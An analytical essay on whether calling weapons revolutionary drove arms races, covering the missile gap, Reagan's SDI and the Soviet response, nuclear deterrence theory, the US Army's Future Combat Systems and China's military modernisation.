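An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour, and nobody could stop it on the way. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and in October used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that bombers were becoming obsolete and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

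Americans had very little evidence to check this against, and the forecasts were alarming. According to the national intelligence estimate of August 1958, Soviet industry had the capacity to field 100 ICBMs within about a year of the first deployment and 500 within two or three years. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop published higher numbers that year, and Senator John F. Kennedy and others repeated them.

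| ICBMs forecast by Alsop | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | 100 |
| 1960 | 30 | 500 |
| 1961 | 70 | 1,000 |
| 1962 | 130 | 1,500 |
| 1963 | 130 | 2,000 |

In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. Historians usually put the number ready for use at about four. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, took hours to fuel and needed an enormous launch pad, so Khrushchev had decided to build very few and wait for a better one.

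The United States was already developing long-range missiles before this forecast. President Eisenhower had given the Atlas ICBM the highest priority in 1955, and work on the submarine-launched Polaris began in 1956. The forecast mattered for how many missiles to buy and how quickly. The Gaither Committee, which reported to Eisenhower in November 1957, wanted to raise the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600. Eisenhower, who had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes, doubted the missile gap and rejected most of the committee's proposals. He did speed up several programmes, and in December 1957 the NATO allies agreed to take American intermediate-range missiles, some of which went to Turkey. Khrushchev later gave the missiles in Turkey as one of his reasons for putting Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

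Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there wasn't one. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines and enough factory capacity to make the new Minuteman ICBM twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 submarine-launched missiles.

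McNamara explained the purchases in a speech in September 1967. He said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and the United States had insured against that. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He was defending his own record six years later, but defence secretaries rarely say in public that they bought too much.

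In the missile gap scare, unlike the dreadnought scare, nearly everyone was right about the weapon itself, because the ICBM did change war. But Americans were wrong about how many the Soviet Union had, and they were quick to believe large numbers because being a year or two behind looked fatal. Secrecy contributed as much to the scare as talk of revolution did. Khrushchev was responsible for much of that talk, and he also hid his launch pads. If he had let Americans count them, the talk would have had little effect.

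In Moscow the same idea first led to cuts. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would reduce the armed forces by 1.2 million men, about a third, arguing that missiles now mattered more than soldiers. He seems to have embraced the idea partly because it would save money. In July 1961 he suspended the cuts and raised the defence budget, pointing to Kennedy's increases. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs, a number Alsop had forecast for 1961. Khrushchev's humiliation over Cuba and his fall in 1964 probably contributed as much to this buildup as the American purchases did.

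### Reagan's missile shield

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its more ambitious designs called for directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) in space that would destroy Soviet missiles as they climbed. This was an unusually strong case of revolution framing, because Reagan was promising to undo the nuclear revolution with another one, using machines that nobody had built.

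For a long time, historians had to judge the Soviet response from memoirs that contradicted each other. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry. Kataev kept copies of official decisions and notes on meetings.

Soviet leaders immediately denounced the speech as an attempt to stop their missiles from retaliating after an American first strike. In private they did very little. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons programmes, planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything linked to Reagan's initiative. It did ask a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons, and the group concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to be sceptical. In 1978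 they had closed their own programme to shoot down warheads with lasers because it didn't work.

Podvig writes that the people who built Soviet weapons were quite enthusiastic about the American SDI programme, because it helped them get money for their own. One example is Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites. The project dated from 1976 but had produced no hardware by 1984, when the ministry in charge ordered a demonstration spacecraft. Podvig found no direct evidence that Reagan's speech led to this order. He thinks the most likely reason is that Energiya, the giant rocket meant to carry such payloads, was nearly ready, though SDI probably made it easier to win support for such projects.

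The evidence that an American weapon prompted a Soviet one is better for a project unrelated to SDI. In November 1984, the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a rocket that a fighter aircraft would fire at satellites, two weeks after the United States had tested a similar weapon for the second time. Its sponsors did not present it as an answer to SDI, but used what Podvig calls a proven argument, that the Soviet Union had to have whatever the Americans had. The speech announcing SDI took more than two years to produce a Soviet programme.

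The leadership approved that programme on 15 July 1985 as two large research packages. D-20 covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000 covered weapons in space and weapons against satellites. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multi-layered shield, with no commitment to deploy one. The antisatellite part of SK-1000 listed satellites belonging to the American missile defence among its targets, which is the clearest documentary trace of the American programme in any of the three cases.

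Much of the work in the packages predated Reagan's speech. D-20 centred on the defence of Moscow, for which the government had approved the next two generations of interceptors in 1978. SK-1000 covered nearly every Soviet space launcher and satellite programme then running, including the Energiya rocket and the Mir space station. Podvig suspects that these programmes were bundled with the response to SDI to make their funding safer. Some projects were new, such as the Kamin space mines and Naryad-V, a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon, but most of the new work was research on paper.

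The leaders who approved this were worried about the nuclear confrontation and military spending. According to Podvig, those with doubts had no alternative to offer when the arms industry presented a finished plan. Washington was also debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range weapons, and in Moscow arms control seemed to be falling apart. Podvig (2013) argues that Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become leader in March 1985, pressed the Americans to limit SDI partly because limits would help him restrain his own arms makers.

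Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it substantially increased the burden of Soviet military spending. He warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judged by the hardware that engineers built and tested. On that evidence, the expensive projects dated from before 1983, and most of the rest never got beyond plans.

The policy changed after Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and failed to agree, largely because Reagan would not accept limits on SDI. The change was clearest in Skif. In 1985 the leadership had ordered Skif's builders to fly something by 1986, even a mock-up. In February 1987 officials cancelled onboard experiments that looked like weapons tests, because Gorbachev was trying to ban such tests. The Politburo allowed the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the rocket worked, but the spacecraft failed to reach orbit.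 By September all work on the follow-on spacecraft had stopped.

Two days after Reykjavik the Politburo had asked for ways to defeat a shield. This led to two programmes, which the leadership approved in 1987. Engineers proposed missiles that burned out sooner, so that lasers had less time to hit them, and missiles that spun, so that a laser could not overheat one spot. They also proposed decoys, and a version of the largest Soviet ICBM with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence eight targets early in the flight. One of the programmes, aimed at the shield's satellites, would have cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. Once they knew they could defeat a shield cheaply, the leaders were confident enough to cut missiles without first getting limits on SDI. At the Washington summit in December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the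 INF Treaty, which abolished the two countries' ground-based intermediate-range missiles.

The missile countermeasures were contingency plans for more and better missiles in case the talks failed, and Moscow put none of them into service at the time. Podvig concludes that SDI encouraged the Soviet Union to invest in missiles, although its American supporters had expected it to do the opposite. He also thinks that without the talks the two countries would have entered a new round of the arms race whether or not the lasers worked.

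Americans called SDI a revolutionary defence, but Moscow may have feared it as a revolutionary means of attack, a concern that Americans hardly noticed. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, points out that Soviet officials called the system "space-strike weapons" because they thought a laser that could burn a missile could also burn a city. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that a first strike with such weapons would be practically instantaneous, and that neither side could rely on assurances of good intentions. Reagan replied that the United States had no intention of using its programme to gain an advantage. American physicists who studied the question for the State Department found such attacks feasible but much less effective than ordinary nuclear weapons, which satisfied Washington but not Moscow.

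Westwick also dates the end of Soviet concern later than Podvig does, noting that Moscow kept tying SDI to the talks on long-range weapons until 1989. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space research institute, said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

Many people, including some of Reagan's former officials, believe that SDI helped to win the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological race it knew it would lose. If so, calling SDI revolutionary greatly helped the United States. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles at Reykjavik in exchange for limits on SDI, which is hard to explain if he thought it harmless. Lazzari (2008) argues in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* that SDI gave Gorbachev a strong incentive to negotiate, alongside the economic crisis, Soviet domestic politics and other Western policies, but that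 he would probably have sought an end to the Cold War without it.

Podvig thinks SDI had less influence on Soviet policy than that. The Soviet Union agreed to return to arms talks in November 1984, before its planners had begun to take SDI into account, and it returned with much the same positions it had held in 1983. He found no sign that it ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI, and he reads the Reykjavik offer as an attempt to remove an obstacle to cuts that Gorbachev already wanted. He also found that efficiency in military spending did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI, which weakens the argument that fear of the cost drove those decisions. The Kataev papers come from one official in one part of the system, though, and may be better evidence of what the arms industry wanted than of what Gorbachev feared.

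On either reading, Reagan's speech gave the Soviet arms industry a better argument for projects it already had, but it did not make the Soviet Union build a shield. The industry got what it wanted for about two years. Then cheap countermeasures and negotiations that were working gave Gorbachev an alternative.

### The nuclear revolution

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the claim that calling a weapon revolutionary makes states race, because many people expected the nuclear revolution to stop arms races. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them.

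Jervis gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither can win a war in any useful sense. A state with this ability gains little from having more weapons than its rival and has little to fear from a rival's build-up, so the security dilemma should ease. Jervis expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and great caution in any that occurred.

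Jervis knew that the superpowers had not behaved like this in every respect. The world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, far more than either side needed to destroy the other, and American planners kept looking for ways to fight a nuclear war and come out ahead. He thought they were mistakenly applying ideas about superiority from earlier wars to a weapon that had made those ideas meaningless.

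Keir Lieber, who also disputes the usual story of 1914, and Daryl Press argued in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that the planners had understood their position. A state is safe only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and that depends on where they are, how well the enemy can find them and how accurately it can shoot, all of which change. The United States spent heavily on accurate missiles and on tracking Soviet submarines because it thought it might escape the stalemate, and the Soviet Union had to keep building to prevent that. Lieber and Press add that nobody knows how much retaliation is enough to deter, and that a country that also wants nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion needs more of them, and more kinds.

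They have the stronger argument about what states did, at least in armaments, but Jervis is more persuasive on war itself, since the superpowers never fought each other directly and took fewer risks after Cuba. In terms of the last section's model, leaders came to believe that using these weapons was enormously dangerous, but they did not think that building another hundred added much to the danger. A warning that makes people afraid of war may therefore do little to discourage them from buying weapons they believe will prevent it.

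China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and then for decades kept a few hundred warheads at most, while both superpowers had tens of thousands. China managed with so few even though both had threatened it. This suggests that the size of the superpowers' arsenals depended on beliefs and domestic politics as well as on the weapon itself, though China was also much poorer, which may explain part of the difference.

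Fear of nuclear war did produce treaties, most of them after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1972 the superpowers signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which all but banned national missile defences. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. They then signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and START, which cut long-range weapons, in 1991.

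The ABM Treaty is the best evidence for Jervis, because two governments that feared each other agreed to stay open to attack. SALT I is better evidence for Lieber and Press, because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the American total of long-range warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s. The two sides made deep cuts only when their rivalry was fading.

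The restraint was also reversible. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. Albatros, a Soviet project of 1987, was a warhead meant to get past Reagan's shield by gliding through the atmosphere to avoid detection. Russia had kept the project, and Podvig records that in February 2004 it tested the glider again and presented it as part of the answer to the new American defences. Avangard, the weapon that came out of this work, entered service in 2019.

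## What did the "revolution in military affairs" do to American weapons buying?

In the 1990s, American officers and analysts talked about a military revolution more than anyone else, and the United States had no rival of equal strength. If such talk raises military spending by itself, the American budget of those years should show it.

### From theory to official plans

The idea entered official planning in 1996, when General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued *Joint Vision 2010*, a plan for how the armed forces would fight in 2010. It said that "information superiority" would let American commanders see the battlefield far better than their enemies could, and that new technology would make their forces about ten times as lethal. The goal was "full spectrum dominance", the ability to prevail in anything from humanitarian relief to a major war. The plan warned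 that armed forces that failed to adapt risked "premature obsolescence".

The planners took "flat budgets" for granted and ruled out a return to the larger forces of the Cold War. They presented the new technology as a way to get more out of the forces that remained, not as a reason to ask for more money. They did not name an enemy. They admitted that they did not know whether deadlier weapons would allow a smaller force, and they were less sure the technology would help in cities and jungles.

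A joint plan does not bind the separate services. When the Joint Chiefs updated their plan in 2000, Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that the services' own visions mostly just coexisted with it.

The army's plan of October 1999 was more ambitious. General Eric Shinseki, its new chief of staff, promised to put a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours and five divisions within 30 days. The army had needed six months to build up its forces before the Gulf War. In the Kosovo war, earlier in 1999, the army took two months to get a task force into place, and NATO won from the air without any American army unit going into combat. *What Happened to FCS?* (Bradford, 2011), a paper for the US Army War College, quotes Shinseki's warning that officers who disliked change would "dislike irrelevance even more". He seems to have had the US Air Force in mind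 as the army's competitor.

George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, had given a similar speech a few weeks earlier. He proposed using a time of relative peace "to skip a generation of technology", and said this would mean spending more. He argued that America was safe enough to take the time, whereas people who call a weapon revolutionary usually argue that the country is in danger.

Donald Rumsfeld, who became his defence secretary in January 2001, called the same project "transformation". He set up an Office of Force Transformation under Arthur Cebrowski, a retired admiral who had helped to popularise "network-centric warfare", the idea that the links between sensors, commanders and weapons matter more than any single ship or aircraft. In the summer of 2001 newspapers reported that Rumsfeld's staff was considering cutting army divisions to pay for new technology. After the attacks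 of 11 September Congress gave the Pentagon so much more money that he did not have to choose between the two. Gray wrote that the attacks barely weakened the Pentagon's commitment to revolutionary change, which he called "a big idea for all seasons". Since the idea seemed to suit every threat equally well, it was probably not a response to any particular one.

### Did spending rise?

The US government's historical budget tables give the following figures, in billions of dollars spent in each fiscal year, without adjustment for inflation.

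| Fiscal year | All national defence | Buying equipment | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 299 | 81 | 37 |
| 1994 | 282 | 62 | 35 |
| 1998 | 268 | 48 | 37 |
| 2001 | 305 | 55 | 40 |
| 2004 | 456 | 76 | 61 |
| 2008 | 616 | 117 | 75 |

Between 1990 and 1998, when the RMA debate was most active, American defence spending fell by about a quarter after inflation, and spending on equipment fell by about half. The end of the Cold War explains most of that. If talk of a revolution raised total spending at all, it did so by much less than the Soviet Union's collapse lowered it.

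Research spending held up better than equipment spending. For every dollar it spent on equipment, the Pentagon spent 46 cents on research and development in 1990 and 78 cents in 1998. A government that expected its current weapons to become obsolete would make this shift. But the United States had shrunk its forces and still owned plenty of nearly new equipment from the Reagan build-up of the 1980s, which might also explain the shift.

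Spending then doubled between 2001 and 2008, or rose by about two-thirds after inflation. In 2002 and 2003 it grew by more than 10 percent a year in real terms, above Wallace's threshold for an arms race, although his definition also requires a comparable rival to arm in response. Much of the money went to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. War funding made up 22 percent of Pentagon procurement spending in the decade to 2010.

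The best evidence that talk of a revolution raised spending comes from the plans for new weapons, since most of them weren't needed for the wars. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reported that planned investment in new systems had grown from $790 billion in 2000 to $1.6 trillion in 2007. But the estimated cost of programmes in the 2007 portfolio had risen 26 percent above the first estimates, so about $330 billion of the $1.6 trillion was overrun. The largest new programme was the F-35 fighter, and the air force would have needed to replace its ageing F-16s even without RMA thinking. But the army's new programme, Future Combat Systems, would not have existed in anything like that form without it, and it accounted for perhaps a sixth to a fifth of the increase.

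### Future Combat Systems

RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) describes Future Combat Systems as the largest purchase the army had ever planned. It was to equip 15 brigades with 18 new kinds of vehicle, drone, robot, sensor and munition, all linked by a wireless network. The armoured vehicles were to weigh under 20 tons, compared with more than 60 for the Abrams tank, so that a C-130 transport plane could carry one. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, and the army then asked RAND to find out what had gone wrong.

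A 20-ton vehicle cannot carry a tank's armour, so the army planned to protect crews with information instead. They would find the enemy before the enemy found them, then destroy him from a distance or avoid him. The slogan was "see first, decide first, engage first". RAND traces the assumption that crews would see the enemy first to network-centric warfare and, further back, to the RMA concept of Andrew Marshall's office.

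The other assumptions had different origins. The hurry to deploy came from the slow build-up before the Gulf War and the embarrassment of Kosovo. The army also assumed that most wars would be tank wars between states, and that a force built for those could handle anything else. It tested these ideas in a series of wargames called Army After Next, which began in 1997 and were set about 25 years ahead. In all but one of the early games, a well-armed regional power invaded its neighbour. The exception was a 1998 game about an insurgency in Indonesia. The organisers wanted the games to raise questions, but army leaders came to treat them as proof that the ideas worked.

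Some of those ideas depended on machines that did not exist. The army hoped to fly whole armoured brigades behind enemy lines in aircraft that could take off vertically. As the vehicles grew heavier, the aircraft would have had to lift about 30 tons, while the V-22 Osprey, which the Marines were developing, could lift 5 tons.

Army After Next had looked ahead to about 2025, which left decades for the technology to mature, but Shinseki wanted the first units by 2010. On 5 September 2001, six days before the September 11 attacks, planners proposed moving the start of full development from 2006 to 2003. RAND attributes the rush to pressure from inside the army, and there is no sign in the record that anyone feared a foreign army would field such units first. The head of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had publicly warned in 2000 that even the slower schedule was risky.

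Officials had promised Congress and the public so much from the new force that they could not easily slow the programme or relax its requirements. People who had worked on it complained to RAND of a "propaganda campaign" that had got ahead of the engineering. The army also put nearly the whole programme on one budget line, which the programme's managers wanted so that they could move money between its parts. Bradford points out that this stopped the army's own staff from asking, for example, whether an existing drone would do as well as a new one.

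Costs and dates slipped as follows. The costs cover development and purchase, in 2003 dollars.

| | May 2003 | November 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $77.8 billion | $120.2 billion | $113.2 billion |
| Systems, besides the network | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| First brigade fully ready | December 2012 | December 2016 | August 2017 |
| Last brigade | about 2017 | 2023 | 2028 |

Equipping one of these brigades would have cost about $8 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing tank brigade. Independent estimators at the Pentagon estimated that buying and running the whole force would cost around $300 billion.

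The army paid for this largely by spending less on other things. The programme took a quarter of the army's planned equipment investment for 2004 to 2009. In the 2002 budget, the army underfunded upgrades to its existing vehicles by $14 billion, partly to make room for the new force. Talk of a revolution clearly redirected money here, and this exposed soldiers to some risk because they went to war in 2003 with the old vehicles.

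The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan disproved the central assumption. Insurgents buried bombs beside roads, and no sensor could reliably find them. RAND concluded that the tactical intelligence achievable at the time could not replace physical protection. The Pentagon spent $25 billion on MRAPs, heavy trucks built to survive explosions, while the army went on developing light vehicles meant to avoid being hit and barely changed its concept of how they would fight. In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced that he would cancel the light vehicles. He said their design did not reflect the lessons of the two wars and gave the MRAPs no role, and he disliked the contractor's fees. The Pentagon formally ended the whole programme in June.

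The programme probably cost closer to $19 billion, the figure usually given, than to RAND's figure of around $14 billion by the time of cancellation. Part of the difference is the cost of closing the programme down, which Breaking Defense's *Total Cost To Close Out Cancelled Army FCS Could Top $1 Billion* (2012) puts at up to $1.5 billion. Its sources agreed on a final total of just under $20 billion. That still leaves a gap of about $4 billion, and RAND's number may be low. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reports that the programme had spent about 60 percent of its development money by March 2009. The 2005 estimate put development at about $27 billion in 2003 dollars, and 60 percent of that is $16 billion.

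Only one of the army program's 18 systems, a small scouting robot, went into production, and DARPA had developed much of the robot's technology separately. Andrew Krepinevich, who had written the Pentagon's 1992 study of the coming revolution, told Breaking Defense that the program was "a very expensive failure, a lot invested but very little harvested".

But Shinseki's 1999 speech also led to a success. He had asked for a medium-weight vehicle that the army could buy at once as a stopgap, and the army chose the Stryker, which was based on an existing Canadian design. The first Stryker brigade went to Iraq in late 2003, three years after the army signed the contract, and the army eventually bought nearly 3,000 of the vehicles.

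### Ten cancelled programmes

Future Combat Systems comes first in *Top 10 Failed Defense Programs of the RMA Era* (Rodriguez 2014), a list that critics of the RMA often cite. Rodriguez blamed the promise of revolution for nearly $53 billion of spending that put no equipment in the field, but his own descriptions of the programmes support only a much looser connection.

| Programme | Cost, $ billion | Purpose | Origin |
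|---|---|---|---|
| Future Combat Systems | 19.0 | Networked army vehicles | 1999 |
| Comanche | 6.9 | Scout helicopter | Early 1980s |
| Joint Tactical Radio System | 6.0 | Common military radios | 1997 |
| NPOESS | 5.8 | Weather satellites | 1994 |
| Airborne Laser | 5.0 | Shooting down missiles | 1996 |
| Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle | 3.3 | Landing Marines from the sea | Late 1980s |
| TSAT | 3.2 | Communications satellites | After the 1991 war |
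| Crusader | 2.0 | Self-propelled gun | Early 1990s |
| Kinetic Energy Interceptor | 1.3 | Shooting down missiles | Around 2000 |
| CG(X) | 0.2 | Navy cruiser | Early 1990s |

The Comanche and the Marines' vehicle both date from before the RMA became fashionable. Rodriguez says that the Comanche was conceived at the height of the Cold War and that the Marines' vehicle was meant for landings like Normandy. Without them, the list comes to $42.5 billion. Crusader is no better as evidence. Rodriguez describes it as a gun for a Cold War army, and the talk of transformation led to its end, since Rumsfeld cancelled it in 2002 because it did not fit the new way of fighting.

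Weather satellites and missile defence also had their own sponsors and purposes. Only three of the ten programmes were plainly attempts to build the networked force that RMA writers described: Future Combat Systems, the radios and the communications satellites. Together they cost $28.2 billion by Rodriguez's figures, a little over half of his total.

The scouting robot went into production, so "no production units" is not quite right either. The radio programme continued in other forms, and some of its smaller radios reached soldiers.

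A stronger version of his argument would be that old programmes survived longer by adopting the new language. The Comanche may be an example. Its designers had begun work long before anyone spoke of a digital battlefield, but according to the Portland Press Herald it was to be "the quarterback of the digital battlefield", and in 2000 the army ranked it as its most important planned purchase. Soviet weapon designers similarly used Reagan's missile shield to win money for projects they already had. But a slogan is weak evidence of why a budget committee voted as it did, and the army gave up the Comanche in 2004.

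The list also doesn't show that belief in a revolution made waste worse. To show that, Rodriguez would have to compare failure rates and count the successes as well. *$46 Billion Worth of Cancelled Programs* (2011) reproduces a list that Todd Harrison of CSBA, Krepinevich's think tank, drew up without reference to the RMA. It has twelve programmes from the previous decade, including a presidential helicopter and a miniature submarine for commandos. *Army Spent Over $32 Billion On Canceled Programs Since 1995* reports an army review's finding that the service had spent at least $32 billion since 1995, almost a third of its development budget, on 22 programmes that it later cancelled. The Pentagon had expensive failures before the RMA too, such as the navy's A-12 stealth bomber, cancelled in 1991. The army's first replacement for its failed vehicles, which nobody sold as a revolution, cost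 another $1.2 billion before the Obama administration dropped it in 2014, according to National Journal's *How the Government Pays Defense Contractors Tens of Billions For Nothing* (2014).

### What did the Gulf War prove?

The belief that information could replace armour rested heavily on the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the 1967 war, and many Americans concluded that technology was the reason for the low losses. Critics had been arguing about the Gulf War for years before the army acted on the belief.

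Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, disagreed in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*. He argued that technology alone could not explain the result, because some Marine units with older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles also lost very few men. Iraqi incompetence alone could not explain it either, since armies had beaten bad opponents before with heavier losses. He attributed the result to a combination of the two. The Iraqis made many mistakes, and better technology made those mistakes more damaging when skilled coalition troops exploited them.

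His main evidence was the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops destroyed a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in about forty minutes, during a sandstorm that kept most aircraft away. The Iraqis had piled sand in front of their vehicles instead of digging them in below ground level, and the piles marked their positions but couldn't stop a tank shell. They also had no proper outposts to warn them. Researchers had recorded the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer with changes. American losses rose sharply when they took away the Americans' thermal sights, and also when they kept the sights but corrected the Iraqis' mistakes.

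A simulation of one battle is limited evidence, but if Biddle was right, the policy of the time was risky. He warned that if the Pentagon shrank the force to pay for new technology, as Marshall had suggested, the cuts might fall on training, which was half of his explanation. He also warned that an enemy who made fewer mistakes would do far better against the same weapons.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, who defended the RMA, had a good reply to Biddle in the same journal. They argued that he had given too little weight to the air campaign, which had battered the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Later wars strengthened their case. Guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the weapons that aircraft used in 1991 and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then the air force and navy had one of the most important precision weapons, a cheap kit, at around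 $20,000, that turned an ordinary bomb into one that steered itself by satellite in any weather. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in three weeks with a much smaller ground force than it had used to free Kuwait. Precision weapons and networks plainly did change war from the air.

The war in Afghanistan then showed the limits of this. In a study published in November 2002, Biddle examined Operation Anaconda, a battle fought there that March. American forces had spent about two weeks searching an area some ten kilometres across with every sensor available, but they found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before ground troops ran into them. Unlike the Iraqis, the al-Qaeda fighters had learned to hide. Six months after the study was published, the Pentagon approved full development of a vehicle whose crew would depend on seeing the enemy first.

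Aircraft could now destroy almost anything they could find, as the defenders say. But Future Combat Systems depended on soldiers being able to find almost everything, and there was already evidence that they couldn't when the army committed to the program.

Gray took a position between the two. He thought the concept of revolutionary change mostly held up under scrutiny, but that the context of a war, above all its politics, decides how much a revolution is worth. He warned against locking a force into a way of fighting that is powerful only in a narrow range of cases. He also doubted that even battle is a reliable test when the odds heavily favour one side, as they did in the 1991 victory that persuaded so many people.

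### No rival to race against

In the two-state model, fear of falling behind is a large part of why a state races, and in the 1990s the United States had nobody to fall behind. So although the RMA debate did not raise the defence budget in that decade, the same language could still be harmful between two great powers. The rush to build Future Combat Systems cannot have been a response to a foreign build-up, which makes it unusually clean evidence that belief in a revolution, together with rivalry between a country's own armed services, can shorten a timetable and concentrate a budget.

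In the early 1980s the Soviet General Staff had the same theory and a dangerous rival, but the government would not pay. Twenty years later the American army had the theory and the money but no such rival. Neither case combines all three, which is the situation people worry about.

The Joint Chiefs expected other countries to react, writing in 1996 that seeking information superiority would "invite resourceful enemy attacks on our information systems". They thought the most troublesome future opponent might be one that improved its forces quickly and used technology to get around American strengths. Gray argued that every revolutionary change in warfare sets off a search for antidotes, which eventually overcome it.

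## Did American talk of revolution speed up China's military build-up?

China is the obvious place to look for the reaction the Joint Chiefs expected. Officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) read American writing on the RMA closely, and Chinese defence spending rose from about $10 billion in 1991 to $292 billion in 2022. But over the same years, those officers also watched the United States win several wars with the weapons RMA writers were describing. China claimed Taiwan, which the United States might defend, and the Chinese economy was growing very fast. Any of these could have led to a build-up without American talk of revolution.

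### Strategy changed after wars

Chinese interest in a new kind of war goes back to the mid-1980s. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, told the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, that a world war was unlikely for a long time. The army cut a million soldiers, and its planners shifted from resisting a Soviet invasion to fighting short "local wars" near the border. Newmyer (2010), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs with Chinese Characteristics*, found that Chinese definitions of the RMA in the 1980s and 1990s closely followed Russian and American ones. Chinese officers were reading Marshal Ogarkov and studies commissioned by Andrew Marshall's office. General Mi Zhenyu discussed the subject in a 1988 book, according to a study by the American China specialist Michael Pillsbury, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists.

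This reading did not change official strategy. *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel 2018) traces the three major changes in Chinese strategy since 1949, in 1956, 1980 and 1993. It concludes that China rewrote its plans only when a recent war showed that fighting had changed and a united party leadership left the matter to senior officers. The 1980 strategy, for example, drew on the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

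In early March 1991, days after the Gulf War ended, the Central Military Commission ordered the whole army to study it. Jiang Zemin, the party leader, said that June, "We really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment." The General Staff advised the commission to learn from the war and reconsider military strategy. But party leaders were divided over the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and Deng's economic reforms, so the army did not get a new strategy until January 1993. The new strategy was to prepare for local wars under "high-technology conditions".

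American talk of a revolution in military affairs can't have prompted this review. Krepinevich finished his study in July 1992, more than a year after the Chinese army began its own. According to the records Fravel cites, the Gulf War prompted it. A sudden threat doesn't explain the change either, since Chinese leaders in 1993 thought their region was safer than at any time since 1949.

American talk of a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) reached China in about 1994. Pillsbury sorted 55 Chinese military authors into three schools. One still expected a long "People's War" against an invader, as Mao had, another wanted to prepare for local wars, and a new one wanted China to follow the RMA, with satellites, networks, computer viruses and strikes on enemy command posts. In 1995 the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, ran articles on the military revolution almost every week. Many of the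 RMA enthusiasts worked for research institutes in the defence industry, which stood to gain from new weapons. Meanwhile, Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, judged that about 80 percent of the PLA was still best suited to a People's War, with weapons designed in the 1950s and 1960s.

Interest in the RMA grew again after the Kosovo war of 1999, in which an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said the bombing was an accident. Fravel notes that foreign armies could learn from Kosovo that precision weapons had improved, but also that troops could reduce their effect with simple measures, as Serbian troops did by camouflaging their tanks.

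The next change was to informatized warfare, China's term for war built around information networks and precision weapons. Fravel dates it to June 2004 and thinks that Chinese studies of the Kosovo war and the 2003 invasion of Iraq were a key factor. You Ji (2004), in *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy*, dates it to 2002. If he is right, the invasion of Iraq can only have confirmed the decision, and the American-led wars that influenced it were Kosovo and perhaps Afghanistan.

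### What Chinese officers took from American ideas

Chinese planners also learned from American military reforms, which You Ji says they saw as a road map that would let China skip stages and avoid wrong turns. In March 1998 Chinese researchers invited a few American analysts to Beijing to discuss the RMA. Newmyer reports that the researchers asked practical questions about simulations, how a division commander stayed in touch with his units from different command posts, and how the Pentagon protected its data. By 1999 the PLA had built a training centre modelled on one its officers had toured in the United States.

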